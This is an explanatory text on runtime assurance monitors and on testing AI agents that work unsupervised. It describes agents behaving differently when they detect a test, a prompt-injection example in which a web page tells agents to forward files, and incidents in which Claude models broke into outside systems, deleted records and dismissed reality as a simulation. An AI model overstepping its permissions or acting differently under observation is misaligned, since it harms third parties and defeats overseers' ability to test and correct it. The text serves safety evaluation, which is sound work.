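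| The monitor's program freezes for a second | The switch comes 10 metres late | 8.9 m/s |
| The sensor doesn't detect the obstacle | The monitor never switches | 10 m/s |

Designers can allow for ice by limiting the vehicle's speed to 5.5 metres a second whenever there may be ice, because a switching distance of 20.5 metres is then enough. This works only if the vehicle can tell that there may be ice, but it is better than always switching at 58 metres. The vehicle would then stop for every object within that distance of its path and could hardly use a city street. No switching distance solves the problem of the person stepping out, because the person is already within that distance when the danger begins. The vehicle has to drive slowly wherever someone could be hidden, or its designers have to exclude such cases from the guarantee.

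This vehicle needs only one formula, but for an aircraft or spacecraft, engineers often can't compute all the recoverable states in advance. The monitor can instead simulate the backup's manoeuvre from the current state and check that it ends somewhere the craft can remain, such as a holding circle or a safe orbit. Hobbs and colleagues warn that predictions of longer manoeuvres may be more sensitive to noise.

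### From factory upgrades to aircraft standards

Runtime assurance grew partly out of the difficulty of upgrading software in critical systems. These systems often run the same software on several computers and use the majority output. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) pointed out that upgrading a minority of the computers has no effect because the rest outvote them, while upgrading the majority makes the whole system fail if the new version has a bug.

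The Simplex architecture runs a new controller while a trusted one stands by to take over. The two can give different outputs as long as both meet the safety requirements. The backup can also do much less than the main controller, an asymmetry that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes as fundamental to Simplex. In one example, a delivery vehicle's backup can't make deliveries.

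Sha sees the same principle in the Boeing 777. Its normal controller is sophisticated, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the limits that the older control laws can handle.

The standards organisation ASTM turned the idea into guidance for unmanned aircraft in 2017. The current version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), presents runtime assurance as an alternative to assuring a complex function during its design. Builders may use software they couldn't certify by traditional methods, including car components whose development doesn't meet aviation rules. The monitor, switch and backup must still meet the level of rigour that a safety assessment sets.

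ASTM also allows for aircraft with a human as the backup. The human cannot step in during a communication gap, so an aircraft could follow the standard and still be unable to protect itself without contact. Beyond monitors, guidance from European and US aviation authorities calls for independent verification of learned components throughout their life cycle, as does an industry standard still in development (cited in *GURU*, 2026).

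### Twelve F-16s saved

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning his F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed him three times to recover. During the third call, software on the F-16 rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor had noticed the problem immediately, but the only person who could move the controls was unconscious.

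The software was the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which the US Air Force introduced in 2014. In runtime assurance terms, the pilot is the complex controller. The monitor uses navigation data, a digital terrain map and the aircraft's performance to predict the path a recovery would take. If that path comes too close to the ground, the backup performs its only manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5g pull.

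Weber (2024) reports in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* that 75% of F-16 pilot deaths occur when an undamaged aircraft is flown into the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. In December 2026, the head of the company's Israeli division gave the same figures as a minimum, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The developers have an interest in reporting high numbers, but it is hard to dispute that an aircraft diving with an unconscious pilot would have crashed without the system.

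However, a count of saves leaves out crashes that the system didn't prevent and needless pull-ups, so it can't be used as a failure rate. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98% of these deaths, but this is an estimate, and a dozen saves are too few to confirm it.

The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot warned during development that pilots would probably switch the system off after a single needless pull-up. To find out when a pull-up would feel needless, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and recover when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers then set the system to act with less than 1.5 seconds to spare, by which time an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

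For the same reasons, Auto GCAS doesn't act during landing or refuelling, at very low speed, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. An alert pilot can protect the aircraft in these cases. An unsupervised machine would have no protection, so its designers would need another backup or a reason to accept the risk.

### Monitoring a learned controller

Auto GCAS usually monitors a trained pilot, but the same arrangement can keep a neural network within safe limits. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested it on a path-following mobile robot whose main controller had learned to steer by imitating examples. The system had several verified backups and calculated during operation which states each could recover from under the current conditions. It kept the robot safe when the researchers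 injected faults and when the learned controller was steering.

The result supports the claim that the main controller can be a neural network, but path-following is a favourable case because engineers can define leaving the path as a distance from it. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) points out that engineers also have to design a new switching rule for each system. When nobody can specify where danger begins, the monitor often has to be learned too.

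*RESCUE* (2026) tested such monitors on learned robot controllers that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The researchers set one monitor to raise false alarms in 5% of successful attempts, but in the test it raised them in 26.5%. With a different controller, a monitor that measured how much several proposed actions differed had a false-alarm rate of 2.3%. A threshold that works in one set of tests may therefore be badly wrong in another.

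The alarms also tended to come too late. For each failure, the researchers identified the last moment when intervening could still have saved the task. In more than half of the cases they could assess, every monitor raised the alarm after that moment. This was partly because the chance to intervene often ended early. With one controller, even an alarm at a random time would have been late in about 73% of recoverable failures. But on one set of tasks, a leading type of monitor timed its alarms no better than random.

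The results were better for a simulated vehicle at risk of collision. *Dual Stress* (2026) reran 85 scenarios in which its monitor had raised an alarm before a crash, this time applying full braking from the moment of the alarm. Braking prevented 82 of the crashes. The researchers have not yet tried the same braking at times without an alarm, so it isn't clear how much the monitor's timing contributed. Reducing tyre friction by a quarter barely affected the warning signal, but the ice in the earlier example reduces braking by three quarters.

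### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Learned components are least reliable on inputs unlike those in their training data. Engineers therefore add out-of-distribution detectors, which flag unfamiliar inputs. Some measure how far an image, or the network's internal activations for it, is from the training examples. Others compare the outputs of several models and treat disagreement as a warning.

*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) combines both methods in a system for automated vehicles. One monitor detected contradictions between perception models, and the other flagged new objects and unfamiliar behaviour by known objects. But the researchers assessed each monitor separately, didn't measure error rates, and didn't test the switch to a backup.

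None of these quantities measures danger. A detector can work as designed and still raise a needless alarm over a bright pink lorry that is unfamiliar but harmless, or raise no alarm when the network misses a pedestrian in dark clothes, because such pedestrians are a familiar sight.

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports error rates for a monitor that checks a perception system's outputs against limits, such as a minimum confidence. It caught 29 of 31 silent failures, in which the perception system gave no sign of trouble. With so few failures, its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 21%. With 95% confidence, it raised false alarms in no more than 3.6% of normal cases.

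Even at that limit, false alarms can far outnumber real ones when failures are rare, as they can with automated judges of test results. If one run in 1,000 contains a silent failure and the false-alarm rate is 3.6%, only about one alarm in 40 would be real. The actual rate may be much lower, but by the 3/*n* bound, showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 normal runs without a false alarm.

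A supervised car can pass a doubtful alarm to a person, who can dismiss it after looking at the camera image. During a communication gap, the system has to respond by itself. It can respond mildly to a weak warning, such as by slowing down, and keep the full stop for strong ones. This makes false alarms less disruptive, but slowing down may not be enough if the danger is real.

### When the monitor shares the controller's blindness

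Suppose a delivery vehicle's main controller uses a camera that misses one obstacle in 1,000, and the vehicle hits those obstacles at full speed. If the monitor uses the same camera and recognition software, it misses the same obstacles, so the vehicle still fails to brake for one in 1,000. The monitor can catch steering errors but not these detection errors. A monitor with its own radar would detect some of the obstacles that the camera misses.

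But the two sensors probably don't fail independently, any more than separately written programs do. Heavy snow, for example, can affect both. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) nevertheless recommends different algorithms or sensors, because exact copies share design faults. *GURU* reports that in nuclear plants, faults common to every copy of the software are the main concern, and diverse designs are the established defence.

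A monitor that relies on the controller's internal signals can also share its mistakes. If a network mistakes a crouching person for a bush, its confidence and internal activity may look normal. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) addresses this by comparing an object detector's internal features with those of a separate, broadly trained model to predict when the detector has missed a person. Both models still receive the same image, so a dirty lens could affect both.

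Auto GCAS avoids much of this problem because its monitor uses a stored map instead of the pilot's eyes, so it is just as accurate when cloud hides a mountain. But it depends on the navigation system, and a navigation error could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore checks the systems that supply its data and doesn't act if one has failed. It still can't detect an obstacle that is missing from the map.

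### What a monitor costs

Needless takeovers are more disruptive when no one is supervising the machine. Suppose a monitor takes over needlessly once every 1,000 hours on average. Over a 30-day gap in supervision, the chance of at least one needless takeover is about 51%. If the backup then holds the machine in a safe state until a person resets it, about half of these 30-day missions end early.

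The monitor could instead return control as soon as the danger has passed, as Auto GCAS does once the aircraft is clear of the ground. A false alarm then causes only a short delay. But a faulty controller may repeat its mistake as soon as it gets control back, while a pilot who has regained consciousness will probably not dive again. Designers can limit how many times the monitor returns control, so that the mission continues after a few false alarms but ends if a fault persists.

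A mission can also fail without the vehicle doing anything dangerous. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that existing monitors mostly guard against immediate hazards such as collisions. It proposes checking whether each high-level command leaves the vehicle able to reach its remaining checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its budget. An underwater vehicle needs a similar check because it could avoid every obstacle and still travel too far to return on its remaining charge.

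The monitor adds more software that can fail. Hobbs and colleagues ask "who checks the checker?", since a second monitor for the first would need a third. The usual answer is to keep the monitor and backup simple enough to verify. Sha adds that the monitor and backup must always run on time and that faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt them. If a faulty planning program can use all of a shared computer's processing time, the monitor may freeze when the vehicle needs it.

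A monitor's logic can be wrong even when its program runs as written, as happened when the battery on Mars Global Surveyor overheated. The Department of Defense considers it a significant challenge to define the boundary of safe behaviour for a complex machine and check it in real time. Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance where a simple controller could do the whole job, because the extra parts would add ways to fail without adding much safety.

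### Does a monitor replace the supervisor?

Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) says that a learned component may still behave unexpectedly, but that a runtime assurance architecture prevents this from affecting safety. If the four premises hold, this is correct for every hazard that the monitor covers. A monitor can also be better than a person because it doesn't get tired and can act within a fraction of a second, whereas the instructor over Arizona could only shout.

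Hobbs and colleagues are more cautious, seeing runtime assurance as a way to increase confidence in a system's safety but still wanting some confidence in the main controller. Their caution is justified because designers have to foresee a hazard before they can build a monitor for it. Tests of monitors have the same limitation. In the space-debris project that Farrell and colleagues describe, monitors detected injected faults, but researchers can inject only faults they have thought of. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs are meant to cover hazards that nobody foresaw, but their error rates are still too high or too uncertain for designers to rely on them alone.

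Current practice with AI pilots is also cautious. The US Air Force and the research agency DARPA are flying F-16s that AI can control, with a human on the loop (D'Urso, 2026, *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification*). This is only weak evidence against monitors, since any sensible test programme would keep a person available at first.

The disagreement is easier to settle if we consider each of the supervisor's jobs separately. A monitor can take over the "sanity check" on sensor readings and stop a machine before it crosses a measurable boundary. It may be the only supervisor that can respond in time to dangers that develop quickly, such as a dive. It can detect some new situations, but not reliably. It can't work out what an ambiguous order was meant to achieve, because it compares the machine's behaviour with a rule, and nobody has written a rule for that case.

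## AI agents that work for hours without a person watching

People often give software agents ambiguous orders. "Clean up the customer database before Monday" could mean correcting misspelt addresses, merging duplicate entries or deleting the records of customers who haven't bought anything for years. An employee would ask which was meant, but an agent that starts on Friday evening may have nobody to ask, and by Monday it may have acted on the wrong reading.

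### How a language-model agent works

Most such agents combine a large language model, which produces text in response to text, with an ordinary program called a scaffold, which gives the model tools and runs it in a loop:

1. The scaffold sends the model its instructions, a list of tools and a record of everything that has happened so far.
2. The model writes its next step, usually some reasoning followed by a request such as opening a file or running a command.
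3. The scaffold carries out the request and adds the result to the record.
4. The loop repeats until the model reports that it has finished or reaches a limit on time or text.

Most of the agent's state is the record and any files the agent has changed. If the model misreads an error message at step 20, the mistake stays in the record and can still affect step 200. When the record grows too long for the model, many scaffolds replace the older part with a summary. If the summary omits "don't touch the billing records", the agent loses that restriction halfway through the job. A short test would end before the record grew long enough to be summarized.

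Models usually choose each word partly at random, so an agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, given the same input.

### Inputs with no natural list

A drone tester can start with a list of factors such as wind and temperature, but an agent's input is any text it may read, including web pages, emails, error messages and reports from other agents. Models read text in pieces called tokens. If there are 100,000 different tokens, there are 10^2,500 possible pages of 500 tokens.

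Nearly all of those pages are gibberish, so their number matters less than the lack of any useful order among the rest. Unlike neighbouring altitudes, similar texts can call for very different actions. "Delete the records we no longer need" and "delete the records, we no longer need them" differ by only a few characters, but the second instruction covers every record. No known measure of distance between texts reliably reflects how differently an agent should act on them. Testers therefore can't group texts into equivalent classes, or divide them into five levels for a covering array, as confidently as they can with physical quantities.

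Some of the text an agent reads comes from people who want to misuse the agent. A web page can contain an instruction for any agent that reads it to forward its owner's files. The model receives that instruction as text, just as it receives the owner's instructions. An agent that browses the public web may therefore face adversaries in ordinary use, and they can change their wording as soon as one version stops working.

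### Asleep, or in charge of 20 agents

Software agents usually go unsupervised because their owners are asleep or overloaded. If one person oversees 20 agents and each needs approval every 15 minutes, the person receives 80 requests an hour, or one every 45 seconds. If a proper check takes three minutes, the person can check only 20 of the 80 and must either approve the rest unread or delay the agents. A log that records only "approved" doesn't distinguish the unread approvals from the checked ones.

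Agents can already work for hours without anyone stepping in. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes seven test runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work and no human turns. If an agent takes one action a minute while its owner sleeps for eight hours, it takes 480 actions before the owner can correct any of them.

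### One average, two kinds of reliability

Developers usually report the share of tasks that an agent completes, but two agents with the same share can behave very differently. Suppose agent A has a 90% chance of success each time it tries any task, while agent B always succeeds at 90% of tasks and always fails at the other 10%. If a tester runs 1,000 tasks once each, both agents complete about 900.

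Repeating each task separates them. A score called pass^k measures how often an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent runs of the same task:

pass^k = the average of *p*^*k* over all tasks

Here *p* is the chance that the agent succeeds at a particular task in one run. A similar-looking score, pass@k, counts a task as solved if at least one of the *k* runs succeeds:

| Runs of each task | A: all succeed | B: all succeed | A: at least one succeeds | B: at least one succeeds |
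|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 90% | 99% | 90% |
| 8 | 43% | 90% | almost 100% | 90% |

For an agent that acts on a live system while its owner sleeps, pass^k (the chance that all k attempts succeed) is a more relevant score than pass@k (the chance that at least one succeeds). Pass@k suits a programmer who can generate eight solutions and keep the one that works, but the agent's actions take effect before anyone can choose among them.

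Testers have to repeat tasks many times to measure agent A's reliability. If trial runs do no harm, its owner can then reduce errors by running a task several times and comparing the results. Testers learn nothing new from repeating a task with agent B, because it either always succeeds at a given task or always fails. They need a wide variety of tasks to find the 10% that it always fails. The owner can then keep those tasks away from the agent, if they can be recognised beforehand.

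Real agents seem to be consistent on some tasks and inconsistent on others. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that GPT-5, a 2025 model, always succeeded at about a third of tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It always failed at about another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, its average success rate would be 50%, and its pass^8, the average chance of succeeding at a task eight times in a row, would be about 33%. An agent with a 50% chance on every task would have the same average success rate but a pass^8 of 0.4%.

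METR normally runs each task six times, so an agent may well fail some of the tasks in the "always" group when it matters. An agent with a 90% chance of success on a task has a 53% chance of passing all six runs. With 95% confidence, six successes out of six rule out only failure rates above about 39%.

Testers can estimate pass^k from a modest number of runs by counting combinations. If an agent succeeds in nine of ten runs, the ten runs form 45 pairs, of which 36 consist of two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 36/45, or 80%. But each of these runs starts afresh. An agent working through eight tasks in one night carries its notes from one task to the next, and a wrong conclusion saved during the second task can spoil the six that follow. Testers can't detect this with pass^k unless they count a whole night's work as one run.

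### What a time horizon measures

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) proposed the best-known measure of how much work an agent can do. The method ranks tasks by how long they take skilled people, then finds the length at which a model succeeds with a given probability. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

To calculate it, METR's researchers time skilled professionals on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and run the agents on the same tasks. They then fit a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time *t*:

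chance of success = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

The 50% horizon is *h*, since the formula gives 1/2 when *t* = *h*. The parameter *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

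Horizons are much shorter at 80% success than at 50%. A few months into 2026, *My picture of the present in AI* put the 80% horizon of the best public models at a little over an hour. If it has doubled every 3.6 months since then, it is now around four or five hours, about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

Even an 80% success rate is far too low for most work that nobody checks. Extrapolating from METR's curve gives a 99% horizon of only about eight minutes, assuming the 80% horizon is exactly a fifth of 27 hours and the curve holds at its far end. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and because a few broken tasks could badly distort the result.

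The exact values are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would turn 27 hours into 12 or 62. METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated some recent horizons, lowering them by up to 20%.

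Progress is easier at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder than two-minute tasks. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Time horizons are growing rapidly, but they are only rough measures.

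### Why 27 hours is not a safe time to be away

A model's horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can complete. METR explicitly rejects the interpretation that a model with a 27-hour horizon can work alone for 27 hours, because agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task, because they don't require a long chain of dependent work.

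A horizon also measures only whether the agent completed the task. Two agents can have the same horizon even if one stops and reports when it gets stuck, while the other tries anything that might work, including deleting other people's files. Only the first is fit to leave alone overnight. A longer horizon may even increase the possible damage, since a more capable agent can get further with a bad plan.

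METR's tasks are also more self-contained than most jobs, with clear criteria that a computer can check. METR has found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes an open-ended task in METR's November update, in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, although newer models such as Opus 5.5 were rated "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

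*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates from METR's tasks of the length of task that models can complete with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. Naam's ratios imply that OpenAI's models reached 80% success only on tasks that take a person about 12 minutes, and Google's only on tasks of about nine minutes. The estimates based on METR's tasks were 33 times as long for the same OpenAI models and 41 times as long for the Google ones.

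Those multiples probably overstate the gap. Naam inferred the longer horizons from a general index of model capability, not from METR's own runs, and some of the companies' internal tasks may have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. But an owner deciding whether to leave an agent alone with messy work should give more weight to results from messy work than to a time horizon based on tidy tasks.

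### Whether an agent behaves the same in a test

Unlike a vehicle's brakes, a language model can behave differently when there are signs that it is being tested, such as a fictional company with an obviously invented name. For example, an agent might act recklessly in 5% of risky situations when nothing suggests a test, but never when it recognises one. If it recognises 80% of tests, testers will record a rate of 1%, a fifth of the true figure.

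The opposite mistake, treating a real situation as a simulation, can be worse because the agent may behave as if its actions had no consequences. For example, an agent might act harmfully in 30% of the situations it takes for simulations and 1% of those it takes for real. If it mistakes 10% of real situations for simulations, it will act harmfully in 3.9% of real situations, mostly in those it misjudged.

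### Simulations that were real

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations during tests. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January. All four took place in exercises built by the same outside partner. Each exercise gave a model a fictional scenario and asked it to retrieve secret information from a target machine. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. The instructions also did not say which systems were part of the exercise. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its released products.

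| Model | What it did | How it treated the setting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Repeatedly described it as a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
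| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts | Concluded that it was on a copy of the whole internet, and stopped once it realised it was not |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems | Attacked after it was unable to abort its task |

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning often called the internet a simulation. But in September it changed its explanation, and it now attributes the behaviour to recklessness in pursuing a task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing.

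One defence of the models is that people had told them something false. An employee whose manager insists that an exercise is simulated might also dismiss signs that it isn't. But this defence doesn't apply to Opus 4.7, which recognised that its target was a real company and almost never questioned whether it had permission to attack. Anthropic tested the defence for Mythos 5 by showing separate copies of the model individual outputs from the run, without the preceding history. Those copies were much more likely to interpret the outputs as coming from a real system.

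The researchers then restarted Mythos 5 from points within its run and edited the evidence it saw. When the evidence made it clearer that the setting was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions didn't meaningfully change. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A mistaken belief that it was in a simulation therefore doesn't fully explain its behaviour. The research model's decision to stop isn't reassuring either, because it continued the attack in most reruns.

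These incidents were rare. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 runs in which a model might have reached the internet, and it found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 of those runs would have had only a 4% chance of including any of the six. But when Anthropic tested Mythos 5 under similar conditions, in a misconfigured exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted systems, the model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Like agent B's failures, these depended much more on the situation than on chance, so testers would have learned more by finding that situation than by repeating ordinary ones.

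Anthropic's pre-release tests had missed this behavior. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and could not be solved within its limits. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in about 30% of the replications. In a simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 incident, they did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. This result does not show whether they would hold back on a real system or convince themselves that it was simulated.

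### What evaluations should add

Testers can begin with runs that last as long as the agent will work unsupervised. Under the 3/*n* bound, a 1% limit on the failure rate requires 300 representative runs without a failure. These are easier to get with software than with vehicles, because 300 copies of an agent can do 24-hour runs in parallel.

Judging those runs takes much longer than producing them. Anthropic's wider search for incidents covered 481 million transcripts. A first automated scan picked out 9.2 million, far too many for people to read, so Claude reviewed them. But one of Anthropic's newer automated monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to treat the setting as simulated. A separate check that examines only what the agent changed would not be affected by that reasoning.

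Testers can save a long run at a dangerous moment and continue it 100 times from there, as Anthropic's reruns of the research model show. This takes far less time than repeating 30 hours of work, and it can reveal that a good outcome was lucky. The results give only the chance of harm from that moment onwards, so testers also need to know how often the agent reaches it.

The test set should also include ambiguous orders. For example, a tester could tell an agent to clean up a customer database when no one is available to clarify the order, and include records that look useless but that the company must keep by law. The agent might correct the spelling, list the records it proposes to delete, and wait for approval. Most owners would prefer this unfinished job to an agent that deleted the records without checking. A score based on completion would penalize it, so the tester has to decide beforehand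 that stopping can be the correct response.

Approval can also change during a task. Suppose a manager authorises an agent to email 5,000 customers about a price rise, then cancels the instruction after 200 messages. Testers can send the cancellation at different points, such as while the agent is waiting for a tool or just after the scaffold has summarised its record, and count how many more emails go out. They should also test cancellation after the agent has passed part of the work to other agents, because a cancellation that reaches only the first agent won't stop the rest.

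Testers can simulate an absent supervisor by giving the agent a way to ask for help and never answering. The agent should wait in some cases, but in others waiting does harm, such as when a fault is filling a disk and will stop a hospital's booking system by midnight. The agent also needs a working way to abandon a task. The early version of Opus 4.6 could not abort its exercise, even though further effort had no legitimate use. Some tests should therefore have no permitted solution, so that giving up is the only correct result. Anthropic has since added such a test to its pre-release checks.

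Testers need to measure damage separately from completion. Two agents that each complete 90 of 100 tasks get the same completion score, even if one of them also corrupts unrelated files in eight of those 100 tasks. Comparing the whole test environment before and after each run would reveal the corrupted files. It would miss anything the agent sends outside that environment, so testers also have to record what it sends.

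### Permissions and the power to undo

Some security specialists think all this testing addresses the wrong problem. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a commentary for the security company Sophos, McKerchar treats the Anthropic incidents as failures of containment, along with an earlier one in which an OpenAI test agent reached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. In this view, long-established security practice still determines the outcome.

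This argument is strong because a permission doesn't depend on predicting what the agent will read. If an agent can only read a database, no email, web page or misunderstanding can make it delete a record. Ordinary software can enforce this rule, and that software can be small enough to test thoroughly. Runtime assurance relies on the same reasoning. Limits also work for money. If an agent that handles refunds can pay at most £100 at a time and £1,000 a night, its owner knows the largest direct loss possible in a night without knowing how the model reasons. Anthropic believes that the four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been properly isolated.

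But people had intended to isolate them. The misconfiguration was in the permissions, and it went unnoticed through runs of more than ten hours. Permissions therefore need their own tests, such as trying to reach an outside address from the test environment before every run. Even correct permissions can't prevent all harm from an agent that needs broad access to do its job. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident, reported by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it took a series of unauthorised actions. No barrier had failed, so safety depended on how the model used its access.

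Making an agent's actions reversible helps if someone notices the error in time. Holding each outgoing email for ten minutes protects an owner who is watching, but not one who is asleep for eight hours. Keeping deleted files for 30 days protects both. The period for undoing an action has to be longer than the correction delay, and some actions cannot be undone at all. The company that Opus 4.7 attacked might restore its deleted records from a backup, but it cannot undo the copying of its users' data.

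## Combining the evidence and deciding how long to leave a system alone

Somebody has to decide before a vehicle departs whether it may go and for how long, because an owner can restore deleted files for 30 days but cannot restore a vehicle that has sunk. Tests, proofs, simulations and monitors each support only part of that decision. Engineers can combine them in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use.

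The case begins with a claim about what the system will do and under which conditions. An argument breaks the claim into smaller claims that people can check, and evidence supports each one. The case also lists the assumptions that must hold for the evidence to apply.

### A case for 72 hours under water

Suppose a vehicle will survey the seabed 40 km from where a ship will collect it. A shipping lane lies between 5 and 10 km from the collection point. The claim is that in this area, in summer and with this version of the software, the vehicle has at least a 99% chance of reaching the ship within 72 hours without hitting anything or surfacing in the lane.

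| Smaller claim | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle turns back while it has enough charge to return | Proof about the rule for turning back | The current against it never exceeds 0.5 m/s (most likely to fail) |
| The planner copes with rare combinations of current, terrain and sensor faults | Simulated search for failures, followed by repairs | Simulated currents and sonar echoes resemble real ones |
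| The vehicle ignores outdated commands when it surfaces | Tests with lost, late and repeated messages | Its clock is nearly right |
| If the planner fails, the monitor brings the vehicle to safety | 300 successful trials with deliberate faults | Real failures resemble the deliberate ones |
| Everything works together for 72 hours | 30 successful full-length trials in a sheltered bay, with the monitor off | The bay resembles the survey area |

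The 30 full-length trials take 90 days. By the 3/*n* bound, they show only that the vehicle fails on fewer than about 10% of missions without its monitor. The claim allows 1%, so it also depends on the monitor. The monitor's 300 trials suggest that it fails in fewer than 1% of the cases where the vehicle needs it. The combined failure rate would then be below about 0.1% of missions (1% of 10%), well within the limit.

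A strong current could make this calculation wrong. The vehicle moves through the water at 1.5 metres a second and turns back with 12 hours of charge left. It gets home in 11.1 hours against a current of 0.5 metres a second, but it would need 14.8 hours against a current of 0.75, so its battery would run out 7.6 km short of home, in the shipping lane. If strong currents cause half of the failures and the monitor can't help with those, the vehicle may fail on about 5% of missions.

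The proof, the simulation and the trials in the bay all depend on the current being weak, so together they give less support than three independent pieces of evidence would. Writing out the case exposes this and suggests adding a sonar that measures speed over the seabed, so that the vehicle can calculate the current and turn back early if it strengthens. The vehicle still needs spare charge in case the current strengthens on the way home.

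### Why some engineers distrust assurance cases

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the safety case had missed the key dangers. Many people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

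The safety engineer Nancy Leveson sees confirmation bias as a basic weakness of the method. People whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She would rather engineers look for ways it could be unsafe.

It is also difficult to express confidence in the whole case when parts of it rest on subjective judgement, as the Department of Defense acknowledges. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in each of the five smaller claims about the underwater vehicle. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all five claims are true is 77%. Otherwise it could be as low as 75%, or as high as 95% if all the doubts have a single source, such as the current. The assessor can't choose between these figures without knowing how the doubts are related.

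Defenders of safety cases reply that only bad ones have these faults. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and rename them "risk cases". Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby want each case to record and answer "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false. Without a written case, the vehicle's owner would still be relying on the current being weak but might not know it. This reply is convincing if someone independent looks for the defeaters and has the power to stop the mission.

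### What the Pentagon's guidebook recommends

The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook recommends building an assurance case from many kinds of evidence because no single method can provide enough. Testers start with large batches of cheap simulations on single components, such as a camera and the software that detects targets in its pictures. They set aside conditions in which the component clearly fails or easily succeeds, and save the expensive, realistic tests for the rest. If the realistic results differ from the simulations, they look for flaws in the simulator, correct them and repeat the batch. They then add components until they are testing the whole machine.

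This procedure saves money, but a flawed simulator can make a hard condition look easy, as it did in the toy-car experiments. Testers should therefore also run some realistic tests on conditions they would otherwise set aside as easy.

Under the guidebook, a system with a validated on-board monitor needs less evidence about its other parts. This reduction is reasonable only for the hazards the monitor covers.

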